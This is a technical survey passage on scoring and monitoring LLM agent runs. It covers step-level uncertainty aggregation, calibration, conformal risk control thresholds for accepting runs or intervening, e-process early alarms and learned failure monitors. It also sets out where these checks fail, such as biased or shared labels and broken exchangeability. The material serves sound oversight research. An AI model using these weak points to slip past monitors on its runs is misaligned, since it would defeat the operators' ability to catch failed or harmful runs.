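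The noisy-or score never falls as a run goes on, so some of its apparent performance may just reflect the number of steps taken. With Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, it ranked runs no better than the step number did. Tests of a run score should therefore include step number as a baseline, using only information available at that point in the run. On HotpotQA, runs that finished in exactly three steps succeeded 77% of the time, while those that reached the six-step limit succeeded only 13% of the time. A baseline that also used each run's final length had an AUROC of 0.645, but a live monitor can't use that length because it isn't available until the run ends.

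A single TC-ECE can also hide errors in opposite directions. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent's forecasts were too low by 0.166 on average at step 1 and too high by 0.320 at step 6. All four combinations of model and task showed overconfidence late in the run, when a monitor may most need to act. Recalibrating the forecasts using past runs cut the HotpotQA TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence. For Llama on ALFWorld, recalibration brought the TC-ECE below 0.001 by giving nearly every checkpoint the same forecast, which made the forecasts useless for telling runs apart. It is therefore safer to report the signed average error at each step and the AUROC as well.

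### Giving some steps more influence

Some researchers have tried to work out which steps matter most. An early method, from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, gives each step's uncertainty $U_i$ a weight $W_i$ and combines them as

$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_i U_i)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps. Squaring gives large values more influence than they have in a plain average. If all the weights are 1, the Harrow scores give 0.13. Doubling the weight of the calculation raises this to 0.24.

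The weights are meant to be higher when the agent seems to have gone off track. A small language model measures how far the steps so far have moved from the question, and how poorly each result fits the action that produced it. In the simplest version, the weight is the sum of these two distances. The main version passes them to a hidden Markov model, which uses the sequence of distances to infer whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track. Training the hidden Markov model requires people to label example runs.

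The benefit of learned weights varied greatly by task. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several facts, the average AUROC across three models was 0.793 with learned weights and 0.645 with the same formula without weights. On HotpotQA it was 0.768 against 0.742, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU it was 0.644 against 0.617. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, a plain average did slightly better than the learned weights.

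Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from information theory instead. They split the uncertainty about the agent's decision at step $t$ into two parts:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + I(y_t;\, y_{1:t-1} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is the decision. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second is the uncertainty inherited from those decisions. Suppose the Harrow agent is equally likely to open this year's report or last year's, and each report always leads to a different calculation. Once the agent has opened a report, sampling the calculation repeatedly gives the same result every time. Before the search, there was one bit of uncertainty about the calculation, all of it inherited from the choice of report.

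Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could take, so UProp samples ten runs. At each step, it samples ten possible decisions and picks one at random to continue the run. The more the alternatives differ from the chosen decision, the more uncertainty later steps inherit. Duan and colleagues then divide the total by a factor that grows with the number of steps, so that runs don't score as more uncertain just because they are longer.

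Across five models on a set of operating-system tasks, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven ordinary uncertainty measures averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited uncertainty lowered the AUROC on the operating-system tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points. The gains over the ordinary measures are modest given the sampling required, which is 500 decisions for a five-step task. The method also assumes that the same decisions always produce the same observations, so a calculator that consistently returns the same result adds no uncertainty.

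Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, focus on the worst moments of a run, because in their view a few critical episodes cause most failures in conversations with users. They first score each step by the largest of four weighted signals: how improbable the model found its own words, how much it repeats itself, how poorly a tool's result matches the action, and how poorly the user's reply matches the agent's message. They then sort the step scores from highest to lowest, $r_{(1)}, r_{(2)}, \ldots$, and combine the top $K$:

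$$\text{TRACER} = (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_{(i)} + w\, r_{(1)}$$

$K$ is a fixed fraction of the number of steps, and $w$ sets how much the single worst step counts. Suppose a run has ten steps, where one scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The plain average is 0.18. With $K = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, the TRACER score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

The researchers tested this with three models on the three domains of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated user can also act. TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations, ranging from 0.673 to 0.809, while SAUP ranged from 0.428 to 0.673. But TRACER uses different signals as well as a different formula, so the result doesn't show that concentrating on the worst steps caused the improvement. The researchers also compared taking the maximum of the four signals within a step with other ways of merging them. Taking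 the maximum beat adding them up in all nine cases, but by only 0.004 to 0.030 in eight of them.

TRACER would also need changes to suit the Harrow task. It skips purely numeric tokens when it measures how improbable the model's words are, and a doubtful cost figure would appear in those tokens.

### Learning the rule from past runs

An operator with enough labeled runs can fit a statistical model to learn the combination rule. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which summarizes the token probabilities of a run in 48 features. These include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A logistic model, with the same form as the probes used to score reasoning, then converts the features into a probability of success. Because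 the number of steps is a feature, the model can learn how much length matters for a given task, whereas the noisy-or fixes this in advance. A reduced version of HTC sets the weights of less useful features to zero.

The table compares the reduced version with simpler scores on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

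| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence over the run | 0.110 / 0.692 | 0.414 / 0.649 | 0.685 / 0.551 |
| The same, rescaled on labeled runs | 0.077 / 0.691 | 0.136 / 0.643 | 0.433 / 0.570 |
| HTC, reduced version | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, most of the improvement in calibration comes from having labeled runs, since simple rescaling achieves much of it. The extra features matter more for ranking, and for calibration on HLE. When both were trained on the same 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, HTC was more accurate and more stable than neural networks. However, HTC needs access to token probabilities and has no direct information about whether a tool's output is true.

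A learned rule may not work on a different task. HTC trained on SimpleQA was slightly better calibrated on HotpotQA than a version trained on HotpotQA. But when Zhang and colleagues trained it on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, the calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 after training on HLE. The AUROC was almost identical, at 0.645 and 0.644, so the change of task worsened calibration but not ranking. Ranking can also get worse, as when moving from SimpleQA to GPQA lowered the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.629.

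A model trained on seven varied datasets, not including GAIA, was better calibrated on GAIA than a model trained on GAIA itself, with a calibration error of 0.118 against 0.142. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.647 against 0.686.

### Testing weighted rules on new tasks

SAUP-style weighting was designed for question answering. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested it on a different kind of task, using five models on each of the three domains of τ²-bench, for 15 combinations. The strongest SAUP-style rule had an average AUROC of 0.434, worse than guessing. Using only the probability of the agent's last message or tool call gave 0.53. To two decimal places, the SAUP-style rule with a hidden Markov model did better than a plain average of the message and tool-call probabilities over the run in six combinations, worse in eight and equally well in one.

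These rules adapted SAUP rather than reproducing it. SAUP requires a written thought before each action, and learning its weights requires labels that τ²-bench doesn't provide. The samples were also small, with 50 to 114 tasks per domain. The test therefore doesn't refute the original results, but it suggests that the weights can't simply be carried over to conversations with tools and users. Tayebati and colleagues' low figures for SAUP on the same benchmark are consistent with this.

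Simpler rules were unreliable too. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the average of the sequence probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first turn alone had 0.23. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest turn confidence, adjusted for length, had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom. An operator who chose that rule on retail data and applied it to telecom would have flagged mostly the wrong runs.

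Asking the agent's model to judge the whole transcript once often worked better than combining scores from separate turns. Across all the models and datasets, including a fourth set of tool-calling tasks, the best whole-transcript score averaged 0.691, compared with 0.628 for the best rule based on token probabilities. Both averages are inflated because they use the best variant in each case, but the token-probability rules did worse despite having more variants to choose from. On the airline tasks, the model's judgment was often no better than guessing, so this method also needs testing on labeled runs from the operator's own task.

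## How does a score become an accept-or-intervene rule with a known error rate?

The Harrow run had a noisy-or score of 0.32. Suppose the operator accepts any run that scores 0.35 or less because that seems cautious. This threshold doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate among accepted runs. The operator would have to look at past runs to tell whether nearly every run with a score around 0.32 succeeds, which would make the threshold needlessly strict, or half of them fail, which would make it far too loose. Reading 0.32 as a probability would help only if the score were calibrated, and noisy-or scores often aren't.

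A hand-picked threshold also stays the same when the target error rate changes. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, tested a fixed threshold on medical exam questions with a model they kept retraining as it answered. The threshold released 82.3% of the answers, and 24.0% of those were wrong. In all 20 repetitions, the error rate stayed within a 30% target but exceeded a 20% target.

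### Conformal risk control for whole runs

Conformal risk control sets the threshold from past runs and a target error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it for single predictions in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), and Opoku and Banahene apply it to complete agent runs.

The operator collects $n$ past runs. Run $i$ has a run score $S_i$ and an audited label $F_i$, which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't. (The subscript now counts runs, not steps.) The rule accepts a run if its score is at most a threshold $\lambda$. The loss is

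$$L_i(\lambda) = F_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{S_i \le \lambda\}$$

which is 1 if the rule accepts a run that failed, and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses a target $\alpha$ and then uses the largest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The sum is the number of accepted failures among the past runs. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the new run is also an accepted failure. If the new run is exchangeable with the past ones, the chance that it is accepted and fails is at most $\alpha$.

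With 199 past runs and a target of 8%, the rule allows 15 accepted failures, because (1 + 15)/200 is 0.08. To find the threshold, the operator can sort the failed runs by score and look up the 16th lowest. If that score is 0.31, any threshold below 0.31 qualifies, but a threshold of 0.31 would accept a 16th failure. The Harrow run, at 0.32, would need an intervention. If fewer than 16 of the past runs failed, the operator can accept every run.

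The extra 1 matters most when there are few past runs. With 11 runs, even a threshold that accepts no failures gives 1/12, or 8.3%, so no threshold meets a target of 8% and the operator has to intervene every time. Meeting that target takes at least 12 runs, and meeting a target of 1% takes at least 99.

### Why the rule works

The new run, with its eventual label, is one of a group of 200 runs. It is an accepted failure only if it is among the 16 lowest-scoring failures in the group. Exchangeability means that each of the 200 runs is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new run is an accepted failure is at most 16/200, or 8%. If the group always contains at least 16 failures and no scores are tied, the chance is exactly 8%.

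Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any loss between 0 and 1, so an operator can count a minor failure as, say, 0.3. Their proof compares the real threshold with a hypothetical one chosen from all 200 runs, as if the new run's label were known. The real threshold is set using the worst possible loss for the new run, so it is never looser than the hypothetical one, and the new run's loss is never larger. The hypothetical threshold doesn't depend on which run is new, so the new run's expected loss at that threshold is the average over all 200 runs, which is at most 8% by construction.

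For partial losses, the rule can be somewhat too cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the expected loss falls below the target by at most $2/(n+1)$, which is one percentage point for 199 runs. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes how to narrow this gap without losing the guarantee.

Opoku and Banahene's version of the theorem includes an allowance for error from testing only a finite grid of thresholds. This allowance seems unnecessary because the same proof applies if the operator fixes the grid in advance, and a coarse grid only makes the chosen threshold more cautious.

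### What the proof assumes

Steps within a run can depend on each other without invalidating the proof, which uses only one score and one label per run. But the operator has to count runs rather than steps as calibration points, because steps in the same run tend to fail together. Ten runs of 20 steps each provide ten calibration points, not 200.

The runs must be exchangeable, and an operator can violate this even if nothing in the outside world changes. One way is to train the score, or choose between the maximum and the noisy-or, on the same runs that set the threshold. The score will then usually look better on those runs than on new ones. Another is to calibrate an agent under different conditions from those it will work in. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models that answered alone, then showed them answers from other agents. The method's sets of candidate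 answers should have included the right one 90% of the time. This fell to 74% when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, although the questions were identical.

The proof also requires that the loss never falls as the threshold rises. This always holds if every intervention has a loss of zero, because raising the threshold only adds accepted runs. It may not hold if the intervention produces another answer. Suppose a run scores 0.30 and has the right answer. The operator accepts it with a threshold of 0.35, but with a threshold of 0.25, the agent searches again, finds last year's report and gives a wrong answer. The loss on this run therefore falls when the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

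Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each past run's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but this can make the rule very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for losses that don't meet the condition. The simplest option is to count only the first answer and have the agent decline or ask a person when the score is too high. The guarantee then doesn't cover the person's mistakes.

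### Choosing among the safe thresholds

The largest safe threshold isn't always the best one. Suppose the 199 past runs give these results:

| Threshold | Runs accepted | Accepted failures | (1 + failures) / 200 | Failures among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80 | 2 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 130 | 7 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.30 | 160 | 15 | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.40 | 175 | 22 | 11.5% | 12.6% |

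The first three thresholds meet the 8% target. Opoku and Banahene choose among the safe thresholds by minimizing

$$\widehat{R}(\lambda) + \eta\,\widehat{I}(\lambda)$$

where $\widehat{R}$ is the share of past runs that were accepted failures, $\widehat{I}$ is the share that would have needed an intervention, and $\eta$ is a cost weight. The weight is the cost of one intervention relative to one accepted failure. If an accepted failure costs the operator $100 and an intervention costs $20, $\eta$ is 0.2.

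Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 avoids 50 interventions but adds five failures, so it is worthwhile if $\eta$ is above 5/50, or 0.1. Raising it again to 0.30 avoids another 30 interventions but adds eight more failures, so it is worthwhile only if $\eta$ is above 8/30, or about 0.27. The best threshold for $\eta = 0.2$ is therefore 0.20. If $\eta$ is zero, interventions carry no penalty, so the best choice under the formula is to intervene in every run.

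The operator can make this choice using the same past runs, even though reusing data often invalidates a statistical guarantee. The guarantee still holds here because every candidate threshold is at or below the largest safe one, so it can't accept a failure that the largest one would reject. However, the formula assigns every intervention the same cost, while a second search may cost a few cents and an expert review much more.

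### Accepted failures and failures among accepted runs

The guarantee limits accepted failures as a share of all runs. Suppose an operator accepts 100 of 1,000 runs and 50 of those fail. The accepted-failure rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, which meets an 8% target. But the failure rate among accepted runs is 50/100, so a user who receives one of these answers has an even chance of getting a bad one. The two rates are related by

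$$\text{failure rate among accepted runs} = \frac{\text{accepted-failure rate}}{\text{share of runs accepted}}$$

The gap is therefore widest when the system intervenes often. In one of Opoku and Banahene's tests, the accepted-failure rate was 5.5%, but the system accepted only 13.6% of runs, so about 40% of accepted runs failed. Khosravi and Huo found a similar gap in a simulation with a 10% target. A method that controlled only the rate over all rounds kept that rate to 4.2%, but 14.7% of the released answers were wrong.

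An operator can meet the accepted-failure target without a useful score. If 30% of runs fail, accepting 26% of runs at random gives an accepted-failure rate of 7.8% of all runs, but 30% of the accepted runs still fail. Lowering the failure rate among accepted runs requires a score that ranks good runs ahead of bad ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) makes this point about language models in general and argues that calibrated confidence is neither necessary nor sufficient.

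Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, discuss when each rate is appropriate. The accepted-failure rate suits an operator who must keep total harm under a fixed limit. With a limit of 8%, a service that handles 1,000 runs a day should have at most 80 accepted failures a day on average, however many runs it accepts. The failure rate among accepted runs is better when each accepted answer has to be trustworthy. It is the rate that matters to the analyst who puts the Harrow figure in a report, because they never see the rejected runs.

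### Bounding the failure rate among accepted runs

The proof for conformal risk control doesn't apply to this second rate, because the rate can fall as the threshold rises. If raising the threshold adds only successful runs, failures make up a smaller share of the accepted runs.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at each threshold they test. If a threshold accepts $m$ past runs and $k$ of them failed, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

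$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate were $b$. With $\delta = 5\%$, a true rate above $b$ would produce $k$ or fewer failures less than 5% of the time.

In the table above, the threshold of 0.10 accepts 80 runs with two failures. If the operator had picked it in advance, the bound would be 7.7%, just under an 8% target. But Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the best threshold, which makes it more likely that one looks good by chance. They therefore divide $\delta$ by the number of search steps. With 199 runs, the search takes eight steps, which raises the bound for the same threshold to 10.8%. Even a threshold with no failures would need 61 accepted runs to meet the target.

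The method works well with plenty of data. With about 5,000 labeled images and a target error rate of 1%, an image classifier accepted 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong. The bound on the error rate held with 99.9% confidence. The method assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, which is stronger than exchangeability. An operator is also unlikely to have 5,000 audited agent runs.

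Bai and Jin's method assumes only exchangeability and handles runs in batches. It targets the failure rate among accepted runs, averaged over batches, with a batch counted as zero if it has no accepted runs. This average can hide bad batches. If the system accepts nothing in half of the batches and 16% of its accepted runs fail in each of the others, the average is 8%. With one run per batch, the measure is the share of all runs that are accepted and fail, so the method is most informative when the system accepts many runs in each batch.

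### Guarantees for one calibration set, and over time

The 8% guarantee from conformal risk control is also an average over all the sets of past runs that the operator might have collected, so any particular set may give a threshold that is too loose. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a 48% chance that the true rate exceeds a 10% target with 500 calibration points. For the example with 199 independent runs, a similar calculation gives a 47% chance that the true accepted-failure rate is above 8%, and about a 15% chance that it is above 10%.

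An operator who wants more certainty has to allow fewer accepted failures. Operators also tend to recalibrate as new labels arrive, and each new threshold is another chance to exceed the target. Hultberg and colleagues therefore subtract a safety margin from the target. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, but slowly enough to cover every threshold the operator will ever set. Here is what each kind of guarantee allows with a target of 8%:

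| Guarantee | Accepted failures allowed in 199 past runs |
|---|---|
| The rate is at most 8% on average over calibration sets | 15 |
| The rate is at most 8% for this calibration set, with 90% confidence | 10 |
| The rate is at most 8% for every threshold set as data accumulate, with 90% confidence | 3 |

The last figure rises to 6 if the operator decides beforehand not to set a threshold until there are 199 runs. Without that commitment, Hultberg and colleagues' formula gives no usable threshold until there are 67 runs. Their method assumes independent runs from a single distribution, or a known adjustment for any difference between past and future runs. Its guarantee covers the accepted-failure rate, so a system can still accept few runs and get many of those wrong.

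Khosravi and Huo address both problems. Their method limits the failure rate among released answers at every point in a system's operation. It tests 15 candidate thresholds at once, keeping a running stake for each as if betting that the threshold is safe. For a target failure rate of 20% and a moderate bet, the stake grows by 10% whenever an answer that the threshold would release is right, and shrinks by 40% whenever one is wrong. If the threshold is unsafe, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 300 times its starting value is at most 1 in 300. The system therefore treats a threshold as safe once its stake reaches that level. This takes 60 right answers if none are wrong, and each wrong answer cancels the gain from a little over five right ones.

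The method then uses the loosest threshold that has passed. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays below the target plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. In tests on eight question-answering benchmarks, with targets between 5% and 25%, the failure rate never exceeded the target itself. The method released 53% of answers on average, while ordinary conformal risk control released nothing on six of the eight benchmarks.

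Khosravi and Huo don't assume exchangeability, so the model can keep learning during use. They assume instead that answers with worse scores fail more often, and that a safe threshold stays safe or changes only slowly. A verifier also has to check the answers, including those the system withholds. In a test where the verifier checked only a random tenth of the answers, the failure rate rose above the target at some point in 6 of 20 repetitions, although the average at the end was well below the target. All of these tests used single answers that software could mark right or wrong, so performance on long agent runs with disputed labels is unknown.

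### Who supplies the labels

All of these methods control the rate of *labeled* failures. A poor score makes the system intervene more often but doesn't break the guarantee, whereas poor labels make the guarantee apply to the wrong quantity. For example, if an operator labels runs by comparing final answers with a reference, the guarantee covers wrong final answers but not right answers that the agent reached from invented evidence.

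Random labeling errors usually make the rule more cautious, because most accepted runs are successes, so most errors turn a success into an apparent failure. In the example, the rule accepted 145 successes and 15 failures at a threshold of 0.30. If the labeler mislabels 10% of each group, about 14 or 15 successes will look like failures and one or two failures will look like successes. The number of apparent failures then rises from 15 to about 28, and the operator has to use a stricter threshold.

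Errors in the calibration labels can make a system abstain too often to be useful. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from image descriptions, flipped 15% of its calibration labels at random. The error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, against a target of 10%, but the abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of labels left the system answering only 8.5% of questions. Surprisingly frequent interventions are therefore a reason to check the labels as well as the agent.

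Labeling errors that favor the agent are more dangerous. If the labeler misses 30% of accepted failures and raises no false alarms, a guarantee of 8% on labeled failures allows a true rate of up to 0.08/0.7, or 11.4%. *IntroConformal* warns that this kind of systematic bias could make the threshold too permissive. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that labeling errors can raise or lower the true error rate.

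The worst case is using the same verifier for both the score and the label. If an operator had also used Nandula's quotation checks as labels, all 944 wrong values that passed them would have counted as successes, and no amount of calibration data would have revealed the problem. The labels need to come from a source that can detect errors the score misses.

Language models are the cheapest labelers, but their accuracy can vary with the length of the run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language-model judges on web tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of real successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Missed successes make the threshold stricter, which causes more interventions but doesn't let more failures through. A judge's accuracy on one agent's runs may also not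 apply to another agent whose runs are longer.

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the judge's labels. Suppose a judge finds 60 accepted failures in 1,000 runs, and a person checks 100 randomly chosen runs and finds four accepted failures that the judge missed and one false alarm. Each checked run represents ten, so the corrected estimate is 60 + 10 × (4 − 1), or 90 accepted failures. In simulations, checking 12% of runs in a similar way kept the average error in an agent's estimated success rate to about 2 percentage points. Correcting the judge separately for each type of run left an error of 19 points with 600 human labels and 8 points with 4,800.

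This correction estimates a failure rate but doesn't supply the labels that conformal risk control needs. To get them, the operator can have people label a random sample of complete runs and calibrate on those alone. The sample has to be random because runs picked for looking suspicious aren't exchangeable with future ones. Reviewers also make mistakes, and those in Adeniji and colleagues' study often disagreed, so it helps to have two people label some of the same runs.

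Finally, interventions can leave the operator without the labels needed for the next calibration. If the system stops every run that scores above 0.30, nobody learns how many of those runs would have succeeded. Khosravi and Huo note that checking only released answers keeps their method valid, but the system can then never loosen its threshold. To avoid this, the operator can let a random share of high-scoring runs finish in a test environment and label the results without releasing them.

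## How can an alarm be raised before the run ends?

A rule that waits for the complete run score can't save the computation a failing run wastes, or stop the agent from sending a harmful email halfway through. The simplest live alarm checks a score after every step and stops the run as soon as the score crosses a fixed threshold. However, every check is another chance to stop a good run. If each check wrongly flags 5% of good runs, and the checks are independent, 64% of good 20-step runs will set off the alarm.

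Checks on the same run usually aren't independent, so their combined false-alarm rate is hard to predict. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they flag the same runs, but only 96% if they flag different ones. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms from repeated checks in a related setting, monitoring an evaluation system for changes. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

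Even with a single check, calibrated scores don't guarantee few false alarms. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, imagine a verifier that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and is right about both groups. Of 100,000 runs, 495 in the first group and 500 in the second would succeed if left to finish. An operator who stops every run with a chance of 1% or less would stop 495 of those 995 runs.

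### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running total of the evidence that something is wrong. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If nothing is wrong, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the operator chooses to stop and check it. It is like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the run will fail. If the run is going to succeed, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large fortune is evidence of failure.

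Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If nothing is wrong, the chance that the total *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 10\%$ and the gambler stops on reaching $10. If that happened more than 10% of the time, the gambler would finish with more than $1 on average, which fair odds rule out. The limit covers all the checks together, so the operator doesn't need to know how long the run will be. Khosravi and Huo's test of candidate thresholds relies on the same principle. In the experiment from *Who Drifted*, an e-process cut the false alarm rate to 3%.

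### Turning verifier scores into evidence

E-valuator builds such a total from the scores of any verifier. After each step, the verifier scores the run so far, and here a higher score means that success looks more likely. The total after step $t$ is

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability density of this sequence of scores among runs that end in a wrong answer, and $p_1$ is its density among runs that end in a right one. A value of 6 means that the sequence is six times as likely in a failing run. If both densities are known exactly, $M_t$ is an e-process for successful runs. In failing runs, its logarithm grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process. The scores can depend on each other, because the ratio uses the whole sequence.

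In practice, nobody knows the two densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier. For each step number, they train a logistic regression on past runs to predict the probability of success, $g_t$, from the scores so far. If $\pi$ is the share of past runs that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded. A predicted success probability of 0.6 then gives $M_t = 1$, which is no evidence either way. If the Harrow agent opens last year's report and the prediction falls to 0.2, $M_t$ rises to (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. If the agent then sends an invented 2025 figure to the calculator and the prediction falls to 0.1, $M_t$ becomes 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. This value replaces the 6 rather than multiplying it, because the second prediction already uses both scores. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold from Ville's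 inequality is 10, so the alarm goes off at the second step.

E-valuator counts a run as a failure when its final answer is wrong. If the invented figure happens to be right, the run counts as a success and the alarm as a false alarm.

Errors in the classifier can break the guarantee from Ville's inequality, so E-valuator uses past runs to set its threshold instead. It records the highest value of $M_t$ in each successful run from a set that wasn't used to train the classifier. A successful run causes a false alarm exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold, so the method needs only one number per run, regardless of the number of checks. The operator chooses a false alarm level $\alpha$ and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails because the past runs were unrepresentative by chance. The method sorts the maxima and picks one high enough to meet both targets as the threshold.

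With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this takes at least 29 successful runs. With exactly 29, the threshold is the highest of their maxima. It would be too low only if none of the 29 maxima were in the top 10% of possible maxima, which has a probability of $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. With fewer than 29 runs, the method never raises an alarm. With 100, the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues make $\alpha$ and $\delta$ add up to the overall target. They split a 10% target into $\alpha = 9\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, which requires 49 successful runs, plus the runs that train the classifier.

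According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), this guarantee is weaker than the exact one because it holds only with high probability over the calibration data, but the alarm can catch more failures. The guarantee also requires future successful runs to resemble past ones. It limits only false alarms, so a useless verifier could satisfy it while missing nearly every failure. An operator who is more concerned about missed failures can swap the roles of successful and failed runs to limit the rate of missed failures instead.

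Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and questions, using 20% of the data for calibration. For the tool-using agents, Claude 3.5 Haiku was the verifier and estimated the chance of success after every tool call. The table shows results on HotpotQA with a false alarm target of 40%.

| Alarm | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, fixed threshold | 84% | 60% |
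| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw verifier score, threshold from past maxima | 36% | 12% |

A sound threshold isn't enough. In the last row, the same procedure used raw scores instead of the ratio and caught fewer than half as many failures. E-valuator met its false alarm targets on all six datasets, but 40% is a loose target, and few operators would want to stop three in ten good runs. The verifier was also weak on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.65.

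### The alarm in ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene also propose an alarm based on Ville's inequality, but it accumulates failures rather than scores:

$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \exp\{\eta_s (R_s - \alpha) - \psi_s\}$$

The loss $R_s$ from step or run $s$ is 1 for an accepted failure and 0 otherwise. The target rate is $\alpha$, and the size of the bet is $\eta_s$. The correction $\psi_s$ keeps the expected value of each factor at or below 1 while the failure rate is acceptable. The alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches $1/\delta$.

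For example, with a target of 8% and $\eta_s = 1$, a correction of about 0.049 meets this condition. Each failure then multiplies the total by 2.39, and each success multiplies it by 0.88. If $\delta$ is 5%, the threshold is 20, which the total reaches after four failures in a row from the start.

$R_s$ depends on the audited label, which usually arrives after the run ends, so the alarm can work during a run only if a validator reports failures immediately, for instance by repeating each calculation. Replacing $R_s$ with the step score would make the total available in time, but the false alarm guarantee would then require a new limit on the average score during acceptable runs.

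The alarm seems better suited to monitoring a stream of finished runs, where it could show that an agent's failure rate has risen above the target. Opoku and Banahene's experiments measure accepted failures and interventions, but not how early or how often this alarm goes off.

### Learning warning signs from past runs

Other researchers train a monitor to recognize runs that will fail. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the text record of the agent's actions and their results. Ruan and colleagues use probes on the agent's internal activations. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes small language models to judge the latest steps of coding agents. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) monitors both conversations and agent runs. All four monitors learn from final outcomes, so nobody has to label individual steps.

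| System | Signal | Limit on false alarms | Measured savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Text of every step so far | 10% on average over calibration sets | Not measured |
| Ruan and colleagues | Internal activations in rounds 1 to 6 | Chosen by the operator, guaranteed only after a separate test | 25% to 60% of tokens, for a 10% limit |
| Liang and colleagues | Text of the last three steps, and the step number | 5% on calibration runs, no guarantee on different tasks | Up to 31% of the cost per solved task with the main model |
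| Baidya and colleagues | Text of every turn so far | None | Monitoring over 1,000 times cheaper than with GPT-5.2 |

PrefixGuard converts each step into a record of the action, tool, arguments and result, and assigns it to one of 16 or 32 learned categories. A small recurrent network then updates the risk estimate after every step, without calling a language model. With a 10% false alarm target, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs on four agent benchmarks. Huang and colleagues haven't tested it on unseen tasks or agents, or measured whether its warnings improve results.

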